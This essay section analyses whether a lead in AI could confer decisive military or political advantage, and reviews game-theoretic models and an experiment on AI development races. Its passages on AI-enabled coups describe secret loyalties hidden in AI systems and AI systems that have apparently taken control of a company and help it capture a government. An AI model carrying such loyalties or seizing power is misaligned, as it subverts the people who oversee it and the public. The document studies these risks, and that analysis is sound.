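Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party could use an AI lead to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard, who writes on AI and education, agrees that democracies need to keep up but thinks Amodei leaves out most of the argument. A country also has to obtain the minerals, make the parts, build the factories, train the engineers and move the drones to the war, and the country with the best model might be worse at all of these. The United States could have the best model for mathematics while China has AI running in more factories and vehicles.

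A leader's AI might speed up the construction itself. The usual precedent is Willow Run, the bomber factory Ford built for the American government in the Second World War. Three years after the government's request, the factory was producing a bomber an hour. AI 2027 assumes that superintelligence could convert industry to a new purpose in about one year. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, expresses scepticism about that speed but defers to colleagues who studied the question more closely.

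Even one year is long compared with current leads, so the first developer would need either a lead that kept growing or a weapon that existing factories could make quickly.

New weapons also need testing. AI could run simulations, but these are only as good as the knowledge that goes into them, and some failures appear only in use. JS Denain and Anson Ho of Epoch AI think this kind of difficulty gets too little attention. According to *The Epoch Brief*'s summary, they argue that predictions about automated research producing nanotechnology or vast structures in space often rest on AI becoming more capable, with little analysis of how hard those things are to build. They suggest working through the engineering under explicit assumptions about what the AI can do, which would also help settle some of the disagreement about weapons.

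### Nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons are the largest obstacle to military dominance, because a country far behind in AI can still destroy an attacker's cities. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes two ways the leader might try to remove that threat. The leader could locate and destroy the rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that lets nothing through.

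Either would have to be almost perfect. Suppose a rival has 200 warheads and the attacker has the same independent chance of stopping each one.

| Chance of stopping each warhead | Average number that get through | Chance of stopping all 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 0.004% |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |

At 99%, an attacker should expect to lose about two cities if each surviving warhead hits one. In reality the chances would be correlated. A method that found one submarine might find them all, which would make complete success more likely, but a mistake in the method could leave the whole fleet intact. Nobody could rehearse the full attack, so the attacker would have to trust its AI's estimate of the odds.

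The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could defeat such methods and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. A defender can add decoys, move its launchers more often or build more missiles, usually with technology it already has. Other analysts expect spies to make any advantage short-lived. These are good reasons to doubt that a few months' lead would be enough for dominance, but they are weaker if the leader's AI has already made decades of scientific progress.

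Deterrence could also fail because of fear alone. Rendall and colleagues warn that a government which wrongly believed its weapons were about to become useless might be quicker to fire them in a crisis. AI capabilities are harder to measure than numbers of aircraft or missiles, so two governments could look at the same evidence and disagree about who was stronger.

### Faster military planning

A military with better AI might sort intelligence, choose targets and organise supplies much faster than an opponent's human staff. Unlike a new weapon, the AI would work with existing forces, so it could take effect soon after it was ready. But officers would have to connect it to their systems, learn when to rely on it, and probably change how they give orders. Even with faster planning, they would still have to wait for ammunition and other supplies to arrive.

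The opponent would try to deceive the AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that today's leading models are vulnerable to clever manipulation, and that people under time pressure may rely on them too much. AI may also miss things that people grasp intuitively. They cite the strategist Kenneth Payne, who notes that an AI that assumed its opponents were perfectly rational might have made mistakes during the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

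A rival's speed could even make a weaker nuclear power more dangerous. A government that feared an attack would be over before its leaders could respond might automate the decision to launch its nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, the "dead hand", for a similar purpose. The faster side would then be no safer from nuclear attack, even though it would win more conventional battles.

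### Four years with the only atomic bombs

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, yet it did not dominate the world. Its monopoly prevented neither the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia nor the Soviet blockade of West Berlin.

One reason is that the United States had few bombs, with nine in 1946 and about 50 in 1948. The Soviet army was large enough to threaten western Europe whatever happened to Soviet cities. American leaders were also unwilling to start another war, although according to *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack the Soviet Union in 1947, before it had a bomb. Meanwhile, spies inside the American programme were helping the Soviet Union build one.

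The case shows that a country can be the only one with the world's most powerful weapon for four years and still lack either enough of those weapons or the will to use them for conquest. But a more ruthless government might have attacked once it had enough bombs. A decisive strategic advantage, in Bostrom's sense, also requires only the ability to dominate, even if the leader never uses it.

AI is also easier to copy than bombs were. Each bomb needed its own uranium or plutonium, which took huge factories to produce, whereas a developer can run as many copies of a finished model as its chips allow. The shortage of bombs in 1946 is therefore a good guide to a shortage of AI-designed drones, which also have to be manufactured, but a poor guide to hacking, which a developer can expand by running more copies of the model.

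### Small forces that conquered large states

Some conquests of much larger societies suggest the opposite. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with several hundred men, and he took the Aztec capital in 1521. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with fewer than 200 men. A commenter on Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* took such cases as evidence that a modest technological advantage can be enough.

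The Spaniards' advantage may not have been modest. They had steel, guns and horses, none of which their opponents had, and a follower a few months behind in AI would face a much smaller gap. The Spaniards also had luck and help. Tens of thousands of local allies fought for Cortés, smallpox killed much of the population, and the Incas had just been through a civil war. Famous conquests are also a biased sample because they leave out failures such as Pánfilo de Narváez's expedition. In 1528, he led about 300 men inland through Florida with much the same equipment, and only four of them reached Mexico.

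The strongest lesson from the conquests is that a small group can take over a society by political means, without being stronger than the whole of it. Pizarro and Cortés won by seizing rulers, exploiting divisions and recruiting allies. An AI very good at strategy and persuasion might help a small group do the same.

The British East India Company is an even closer parallel, since it was a private business. In 1757 its army of about 3,000 defeated a far larger force at Plassey after the company had secretly won over one of the enemy's commanders. Eight years later it gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal, which helped pay for further conquests. But the company never gained control of Britain and remained subject to its government. Parliament regulated it more and more tightly, and in 1858 the British government took over its territory.

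Another commenter on Kokotajlo's review suggested that European countries together almost had a decisive advantage over everyone else. But they were close rivals, and none of them came to rule the world. American AI companies are in a similar position today, ahead of most of the world but roughly level with each other.

### Taking over a government from inside

Christiano accepts that a major power could pull ahead in technology and eventually win a war easily, and that this could happen faster as progress accelerates, but he does not think the same is true of smaller organisations such as companies. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones. In his scenario, a company uses AI to help it take over the American government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery", rather than by going to war with the United States. He usually imagined that AI systems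 had already taken control of the company.

The two positions are compatible. If a company captures the government of a leading country, it gains an army, a nuclear arsenal and the legal power to shut down its competitors. It therefore needs an advantage only over the people who could stop it at home, which might be much smaller than the one needed to defeat China or the United States. Another commenter suggested an upper limit on what world domination requires, which is that an AI controlling more than half of the world's output could probably win by ordinary military force. Persuasion or a coup might require far less, but nobody has a good way to estimate how much less.

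Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine this possibility in *AI-enabled coups*. They think the people most likely to stage such a coup are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that it could happen even in an established democracy. Today even a dictator depends on soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government, and these people can refuse. AI that surpasses human experts in areas such as strategy, weapons development and hacking could remove that check in three ways:

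- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey them personally.
- Someone could build a secret loyalty into an AI system, which then spreads through the government and the armed forces.
- A few people could keep the most powerful AI for themselves, so that nobody else could match their planning or hacking.

The second way does not require a company to be far ahead, since any company that sells AI to a government could in principle hide a loyalty in its product, even if the government also buys from others. Automated coding could still make this easier. Dozens or hundreds of people work on a major model today, and any of them might notice something wrong and report it. If AI did most of the work, fewer people would be in a position to do so.

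Many obstacles still stand between a lead in AI and military or political dominance. Replacing the people in armies and ministries with AI would take years of purchasing, testing and legal changes, during which auditors could check the systems for hidden loyalties. Courts, legislatures and rival companies would also resist, using capable AI of their own. A largely automated company would also be easier for a government to take over and run than one that depends on its engineers, who may leave if it is seized. This is one reason to worry more about heads of state, who already command the army, than about company bosses.

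AI might also persuade people to hand over power. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* treats persuasion as an ordinary skill that AI can learn, with no reason to think the most charismatic humans are at the limit of what is possible. It only weakly predicts superhuman persuasion, and opponents could counter with persuasive AI of their own. The danger would be greatest if only one group had this ability and the public did not know.

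### Would rivals attack before the leader won?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that no country would get the chance to use a decisive lead, because its rivals would sabotage the project first. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* explains the reasoning. A state that builds superintelligence can threaten its rivals' security if it keeps control of it, and puts everyone in danger if it loses control. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project either way, by methods ranging from cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. If every country knows this, the threat alone may be enough to prevent a bid for dominance. The proposal is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

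The parallel with the Cold War is loose. Under nuclear deterrence, a country risks retaliation if it uses its weapons, and a missile attack is hard to miss. This proposal would have to deter a country from building an AI system, inside data centres that also do ordinary work. Critics have questioned whether rivals would notice in time, whether they could agree on how much AI progress is too much, and whether sabotage would do more than delay a project that keeps copies of its work elsewhere. If AI research accelerated sharply, a rival might have only months to decide whether to act.

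A threat to bomb another nuclear power's data centres is also dangerous to carry out, which makes it hard to believe. Cyberattacks carry less risk of war, but they would be less reliable against a leader whose AI was unusually good at cyberdefence. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that capable nations would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone endorsed it, and that the right measures could make the situation safer. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the idea is reckless, but it doesn't show that sabotage would work.

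Rivals might also attack targets other than data centres. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that China might move against Taiwan if it believed American companies were close to human-level AI. An overwhelming American lead could make Chinese leaders think they were running out of time to act. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes the same pressure on a country three months behind, which must choose between giving in and doing something desperate. It adds that both sides might prefer a deal if they saw the danger early enough.

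Foreign sabotage would be little protection against a coup. A group that used AI to take over its own government might not need a giant new project that other countries could detect, and by the time they noticed the coup, the group would have the country's nuclear arsenal to deter them.

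## Why would a winner-take-all prize make developers less careful?

If a company's managers believe, rightly or wrongly, that the first developer of human-level coding AI will win nearly everything, they have a reason to skip safety work that slows them down, and so do their rivals. Economists and AI researchers have built formal models of this situation. In nearly all of them, developers take more risk than they would if they decided together, because a developer that speeds up gets all of the benefit and bears only part of the danger. The models disagree about whether developers become more careful when they can see each other's progress.

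### Trading safety for speed

An early and influential model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety takes time, so it counts against a team in the race:

score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, every team suffers a disaster.

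A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. An enmity of 1 might describe hostile countries that each expect the winner to rule the world.

Suppose there are two teams and both know how far ahead the leader is. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the follower can win only by choosing a level below s − lead. Its chance of success would then be less than s − lead. If it lets the leader win instead, the outcome is worth s × (1 − enmity) to it. So the follower has no reason to cut its safety any further when

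s × (1 − enmity) ≥ s − lead

which simplifies to

s ≤ lead ÷ enmity

The leader chooses the highest safety level that still lets it win, because that level is also its chance of collecting the prize. This level equals its lead divided by enmity, capped at 1.

With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 1, the winner's safety is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%. If enmity falls to 0.2, safety rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50%. The table gives the chance of disaster for other values.

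| Lead | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 90% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Close races are the most dangerous in this model, and the leading AI companies are close together. But the model measures a lead by how much extra safety the leader can add and still win, and nobody knows how to convert a lead in weeks or benchmark points into that measure. The model also gives an argument in favour of having one developer far ahead, since it could be careful without losing. That works only if the leader knows it is far ahead and uses its lead to improve safety.

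### Knowing more about rivals

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams usually behave worse when they know more about each other. The next table applies their formulas to teams whose capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 2.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
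| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

When two teams don't know how close their race is, a small cut in safety probably won't decide it, so neither team makes one. If they learn that they are almost level, the same small cut could decide the race. If they learn that one is far ahead, the leader can be completely safe, but it would have been anyway. In this case, then, the extra knowledge can only add danger.

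One exception is that when capabilities vary little and enmity is low, the race is safer if every team knows all the teams' capabilities than if each knows only its own. More teams usually means more danger, but it can mean less when capabilities vary a lot and each team knows only its own, because then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team rarely wins against many competitors.

The teams in this model choose their level of safety once and cannot react to each other. Real AI companies see each other's new AI releases every few weeks and can change their plans, so information is more useful to them.

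### When rivals can respond

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can change their speed at any moment. A safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a constant rate, slower than the companies' top speed. AI below the threshold is harmless. Once the more capable company's AI is above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would end both companies' profits. Until a disaster happens, each company's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. The model has no finish line or final prize.

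Both companies may race at top speed forever. Alternatively, they may pace themselves, which means that they advance together along the threshold, and that a company with a lead eventually slows down or pauses to let the other catch up. Which of these is stable, in the sense that neither company gains by changing its behaviour alone, depends on the hazard, or rate of disaster, above the threshold. There are two cutoffs:

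lower cutoff = (1 − g) × (α − β)
upper cutoff = (1 − g) × α

Here g is the threshold's speed as a fraction of top speed, so 1 − g is the extra speed from racing. α is how fast a company's profits grow with its own capability, and β is how fast they shrink with its rival's capability. The lower cutoff is therefore the extra profit growth each company gets if both speed up. The upper cutoff is the extra profit growth a company gets if it alone speeds up.

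If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1:

| Hazard | Stable outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing |

Between the cutoffs, the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. In an example with these values and a hazard equivalent to 0.9, two companies that are level would each earn 16% more if both paced than if both raced. But if a company slightly ahead slows down while its rival keeps racing, and starts racing again once the rival has caught up, it earns 1.5% less than if it had never slowed down.

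This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description of competition between countries to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most mental work as well as people. It argues that the benefits of racing may be overestimated and that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race too.

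Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because the companies give up less by waiting for it. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example above, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Pacing is harder to start once AI is far above the threshold, because the wait would be too long. Companies that want to slow down together therefore have a reason to agree early.

Hidden progress makes pacing harder. Companies use their models internally before releasing them, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay before each company can see what the other has built. During that delay, a company can race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. If the hazard is above the upper cutoff, pacing is possible however long the delay is. If the hazard is between the cutoffs, pacing is possible only when the delay is short enough. By their formula, with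 the values used above and a constant hazard, the longest delay that permits pacing is about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6. Outside evaluators such as METR could help by reporting on models before their release.

The apparent contradiction with Armstrong and colleagues comes from how information is used in the two models. In their older model, a team uses it to work out how much safety to cut, while in the newer one, a company uses it to check that its rival is still holding back. The second use is probably more relevant to companies that compete for years, provided they can see each other's progress clearly enough to react.

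The newer model also implies that greater danger makes companies more cautious. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), however, a larger catastrophe does not deter anyone, because the risk enters every player's payoff and cancels out when a player decides when to deploy its AI. This makes sense if a company expects its rival to deploy equally dangerous AI anyway, but less so if the company's own restraint would give safety research more time.

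### Three companies after the Automated Coder

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies similar reasoning to the period from the Automated Coder to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In its model, three companies each choose what share of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. Each also uses 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers. A slower company has more time for safety research, and each month of it cuts the danger at every later stage by about 8%.

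Suppose three companies are racing to build human-level coding AI, and a catastrophe at any of them would destroy the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, each company keeps a business worth $1 trillion, and one of them also wins a prize worth $3 trillion. A company improves its odds of winning that prize by getting there sooner.

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
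|---|---|---|---|
| The companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets the same share for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

These figures illustrate how the incentives work and are not forecasts. The 75% and the 18 months are judgments by the AI Futures Project. The benefit of going slower is also an assumption. If the companies learned nothing from safety research, slowing down would only expose them to danger for longer, so racing companies wouldn't do it and a common rule wouldn't require it.

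The 69-month figure also depends on the supply of chips. In the model, computing power doubles every six months however slowly the companies go, so they end with about 2,900 times as much as they started with. This growth allows research that uses only 0.06% of the computing power to finish. The rule with a 12-month limit is easier to imagine in practice, but it still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

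To see why the companies go so fast, consider one of them deciding whether to finish a month later. The delay costs it 0.25% of its expected value because the rewards arrive later, and another 2.5% because a rival becomes more likely to win the prize. In return, the company reduces the danger from its own research. But this removes only a third of the danger that a delay by all three would remove, since the other two carry on. A month's delay by everyone would therefore have to reduce the total hazard by at least

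3 × (0.25% + 2.5%) ≈ 8.3%

before a single company would choose to do its part. Under a common rule, all three delay together and nobody's odds of winning change, so a reduction of 0.25% is enough.

### Is the prize really what drives the race?

Gan concludes that competition for the prize accounts for most of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule. Gan puts the chance of catastrophe at 75% when developers race and 6% under a common rule. If speed no longer affected who won, the chance would fall from 75% to 12%, closing 91% of the gap.

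But the answer depends on which problem one removes first. Suppose that each company first had to count the danger from its own research in full, while the contest continued. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 33%, and the contest would explain only the remaining drop from 33% to 6%, or 39% of the total. Each problem makes the other worse, as the multiplication by three in the formula above shows, so there is no single correct way to divide the blame. Gan reports the average of the two orders as well:

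| Probability of catastrophe if companies race | Contest removed first | Contest removed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| 25% | 69% | 20% | 44% |

A more serious problem is that Gan did not measure how strongly companies respond to the prize. Gan assumed that racing companies spend 50% of their computing power on capability research, then set the strength of the contest so that they would choose that share. Gan therefore attributes to the prize any part of that spending that impatience and the shared danger can't explain.

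Real companies might spend that much because they think a catastrophe is unlikely. In the model, if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, impatience and the shared danger push companies past 50% even without a contest. Surveys that Gan cites put AI researchers' median estimates at 5 to 10%, but these don't assume a full-speed takeoff and would probably be higher if they did. So we can't tell from seeing a company race whether it badly wants the prize or just isn't very worried about catastrophe.

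In the contest Gan arrives at, a lead also helps only moderately. A company a full year ahead of two level rivals wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with 33% if all three are level. If the other assumptions are right, companies would race dangerously fast even if they expected arriving first to bring only a moderate advantage rather than a decisive one.

### More companies

In Gan's model, companies race faster when there are more of them. When there are two, they spend 11% of their computing power on capability research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe. When there are four or five, they spend 95%, the most the model allows, and face an 81% chance. One reason is that each company has more rivals to take the prize from. Another is that one company's restraint removes a smaller part of the total danger.

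In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find a similar effect when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms. Each firm divides its resources between safety and speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first. With more firms, more of the pool goes to speed. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though the arrival of AGI has a negative expected value for them.

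An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose five equal firms compete for a prize of $50 billion, and there is a 20% chance that the winner's AI causes a disaster costing every firm $100 billion. If the winner collects the prize only when there is no disaster, a firm's average result from competing is

0.8 × $50 billion ÷ 5 − 0.2 × $100 billion = −$12 billion

If the firm drops out and the others keep competing with the same risk, its average result is −$20 billion. It does better by competing, although all five firms would do better if none of them competed.

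This could explain why the heads of AI companies warn about AI's dangers while spending billions to build it. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the economists work, firms may support regulation because common rules reduce the pressure to keep up with rivals. A simpler explanation is that company leaders want rules that hurt their competitors more than themselves, and the model can't be used to tell which motive is at work.

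The number of firms also affects whether limits on chips would help. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when few firms are racing, it can also make AGI safer, because the firms spend some of the extra resources on safety. Limiting chips could then increase the danger. They also find that a cautious public project can help in some circumstances, partly because private firms may respond by becoming more careful.

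### Restraint and openness

One company acting carefully reduces the risk much less than a rule that binds every company. If one of the three companies in Gan's model cuts its capability research to 0.06% of its computing power, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would achieve.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic. In their model, rivals slow down in response to a credible promise of caution, and every company can end up better off. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down too if the prize is large compared with what each company keeps anyway, but they speed up if it is small. Both models require the promise to be believable, and a company that can secretly restart its research will struggle to make such a promise.

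Requiring more safety work reduces risk less if companies can still choose their speed. When Gan raises the share of computing power that every company uses for safety from 5% to 25%, the companies also raise the share they use for capability research from 50% to 75%, which leaves less for their customers. The chance of catastrophe falls to 54%, but it would fall to about 4% with a common rule on speed as well. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on safety audits, to lower risk without slowing the race.

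If all three companies immediately shared every discovery about capabilities, they would slow down to the pace set by the common rule, even if the rule didn't exist. No company could get ahead, so speed would not help any of them win the prize. Each company's research would also move all three forward together, so each would weigh the benefit of faster progress against the danger in the same proportion as the industry as a whole.

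This requires companies to publish all their research immediately, which no leading company does. A delay of a few months would give the discoverer a head start and bring back some of the contest. A company could also keep its best ideas to itself while using everyone else's. Published research would also help foreign competitors, whom Gan leaves out of the model.

### When regulation helps

If cutting corners is only slightly dangerous, stopping it could do more harm than good. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, tried to find how dangerous it must be before stopping it does more good than harm. In their model, pairs of developers race for a large prize, and each chooses to be careful or careless. A careless developer works faster but may suffer a setback and lose everything. Developers tend to imitate whoever earns the most.

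Suppose careless developers work 1.5 times as fast and the prize is close. Two careless developers finish sooner than two careful ones, so they earn more per month on average as long as the risk of a setback is below

1 − 1 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 33%

But a careless developer also beats a careful one outright and takes the whole prize. Carelessness therefore continues to spread until the risk reaches

1 − 1 ÷ (3 × 1.5) ≈ 78%

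| Risk from carelessness | Better for developers as a group | What developers end up doing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Careless | Careless |
| 33% to 78% | Careful | Careless |
| Above 78% | Careful | Careful |

Regulation is useful in the middle row, where the risk is between 33% and 78%. Above 78% it changes nothing, and below 33% it slows down work that benefits the developers as a group. With more than two developers, the middle range extends upwards until no level of risk makes developers careful without regulation.

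The 33% limit seems very high because the calculation includes only the developers' gains and losses. It might be reasonable for a failed product that ruins its maker, but not for a catastrophe that harms millions of other people. If the model included the harm to those people, regulation would be worthwhile at much lower levels of risk.

If developers expect the prize to be far away, they care more about their regular income than about finishing first, careful ones usually do better, and some rules might hold back useful innovation. Forecasts that human-level coding AI will arrive within a year or two could therefore make developers less careful, even if the forecasts are wrong.

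A regulator would rarely know the risk precisely enough to use such a table. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes letting developers choose whether to sign a binding promise to be careful. Only those who sign and then break the promise face a penalty. In the model, this prevents more carelessness in the middle range than punishment without a promise, and it doesn't interfere with low-risk innovation. The penalty is essential because developers could otherwise sign and then cheat.

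Unequal influence among developers might also reduce the need for rules. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) ran the same race on networks in which a few developers compete with many others and most compete with only a few. Carelessness was much less common than when everybody competed with everybody. A regulator could then concentrate on the few best-connected developers. Such networks may describe the wider AI industry well, but the handful of companies at the frontier all compete directly with one another.

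### What the models have in common

The models differ in many details, but in most of them developers go faster than is good for them as a group. In most, additional competitors also increase the danger, and commitments shared by everyone work better than one developer's restraint. These conclusions are fairly convincing because they do not depend on one particular formula.

But the models share two assumptions that make a dangerous race more likely. All of them are built on the assumption that being ahead is valuable, so they aren't evidence that the first developer would gain a decisive advantage. They are also built on the assumption that speed and safety conflict. In practice, some safety work makes AI more reliable and easier to sell, and a company that neglected it might lose customers. Most of the models may also understate the danger, because the developers in them correctly understand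 the risks. Real companies may disagree about the risks by a factor of ten or more, and the most optimistic company has the least reason to slow down.

### A smaller prize or a shared one

The gap between winning and losing affects developers' behaviour more than the size of the prize does. If Gan's prize were a quarter of the total value at stake instead of half, the companies would spend 8% of their computing power on capability research instead of 50%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%. If they agreed to split the prize equally, whoever arrived first, the chance would fall to 12%, the same as if there were no contest.

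*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds profit sharing to Armstrong and colleagues' model. Under a windfall clause, companies promise in advance to donate much of any enormous profit from AI to good causes. If they care about those causes, losing the race is less bad for them, which has the same effect as lower enmity.

Suppose enmity is 1, the leader is ahead by 0.1, and companies value a donated dollar at 60% of a dollar they keep.

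| Share of the prize donated | Effective enmity | Winner's safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10% |
| 50% | 0.63 | 16% |
| 90% | 0.16 | 64% |
| 94% | 0.10 | 100% |

A modest donation does little for safety, while a very large one makes the race safe. But if companies don't value the donations, the clause has no effect on safety, however much they give away. It reduces the winner's prize without making losing any better.

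Even the winning company can benefit from giving most of the prize away, but only if it also values what the donations achieve. With a 90% donation, it has a 64% chance of keeping a tenth of the prize, instead of a 10% chance of keeping all of it. In money alone this is worse, because the company keeps an average of 6.4% of the prize instead of 10%.

Companies might hesitate to join if they expected others to stay out, so Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only once every competitor has signed. They find that companies gain most from joining when the race is most dangerous, and that few would want to leave after learning who was ahead.

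The clause would work only if the winner kept its promise. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with an enormous windfall might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. A court could probably enforce the clause against a company that had won an ordinary market, even a large one, but not against a company with a decisive strategic advantage.

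## Do people and companies take more risks when they race?

There is less evidence that racing makes people careless than one might expect from the formal models. In an experiment designed to resemble an AI race, players tended to copy a rival's risky choices, but nobody played without a rival, so the experiment did not test whether racing made players take more risks. AI companies have shortened safety tests and weakened safety promises, often citing competition. But in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic held back some of their most advanced work, and OpenAI did not visibly fall behind as a result. Most of this conduct looks like ordinary commercial rivalry, and the belief that the winner gains a decisive advantage appears mainly in arguments about China.

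### A race played for money

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them to play companies competing to develop a technology. Their main analysis covers 338 participants. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. They could see each other's last choice, progress, earnings and accumulated risk.

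A Safe choice moved a player forward one step and an Unsafe choice one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and from then on had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it averaged about nine. Whoever went furthest won 100 points, and players who tied split them. Unsafe choices also paid slightly more in each round, but these payments were small next to the prize.

The danger was that a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game:

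chance of setback = maximum risk × share of rounds played Unsafe

The winner's maximum chance of losing everything was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20% chance.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's general attitude to risk, measured with a separate gamble, to predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

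The rules of the game may explain why the maximum mattered so little. The table shows a player's average earnings over nine rounds, calculated from those rules.

| Player's choices | Rival's choices | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | Always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

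A player can take the whole prize from a careful rival with a single Unsafe choice, and that choice is nearly as profitable when the maximum risk is 90% as when it is 10%. But the rival can also choose Unsafe, and then each player needs one more Unsafe choice to get ahead. The maximum risk makes a big difference only after both have chosen Unsafe many times.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group later, after seeing how people behaved in the 60% and 90% groups. Its members chose Unsafe somewhat more often than the others. (One figure caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the test statistics and regressions both support this one.) So people did respond to the level of risk, though not to the difference between 60% and 90%.

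### Copying a rival

The more interesting results come from exploratory analysis, which looks for patterns the researchers did not predict and is more likely to turn up flukes. The strongest was that people copied their rivals. Players who had just chosen Safe had 1.8 to 1.9 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if their rival had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. In the main analysis, a result this strong would be very unlikely to arise by chance alone (p = 0.001 or 0.002, depending on the version).

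The copying effect was weaker in the model that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance, which allows for some pairs taking more risks than others throughout. In that model, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high (p = 0.057, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05). Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs.

The evidence that people play more safely when ahead is even more fragile. The effect appears only after rounds in which both players chose Safe, and its p-value is 0.048 in one version of the analysis and 0.113 in another. When a player had just chosen Unsafe, a bigger lead was associated with slightly more Unsafe play. Position is also hard to separate from habit, because both players start level and can get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often. The claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development,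 has weaker support than the finding about copying.

### Private losses and shared catastrophes

Every group in the experiment competed for the same prize against one rival, so the results show how people respond to a rival during a race. They can't show whether people take more risks in a race than they would alone, or whether a larger prize makes them more careless.

The setback also affected only a careless winner, who lost their own earnings. In a shared catastrophe, a rival's carelessness would endanger careful players too, so being careful would protect them less. Selfish players would also ignore the harm to others. For both reasons, they would probably take too much risk more often if the danger were shared.

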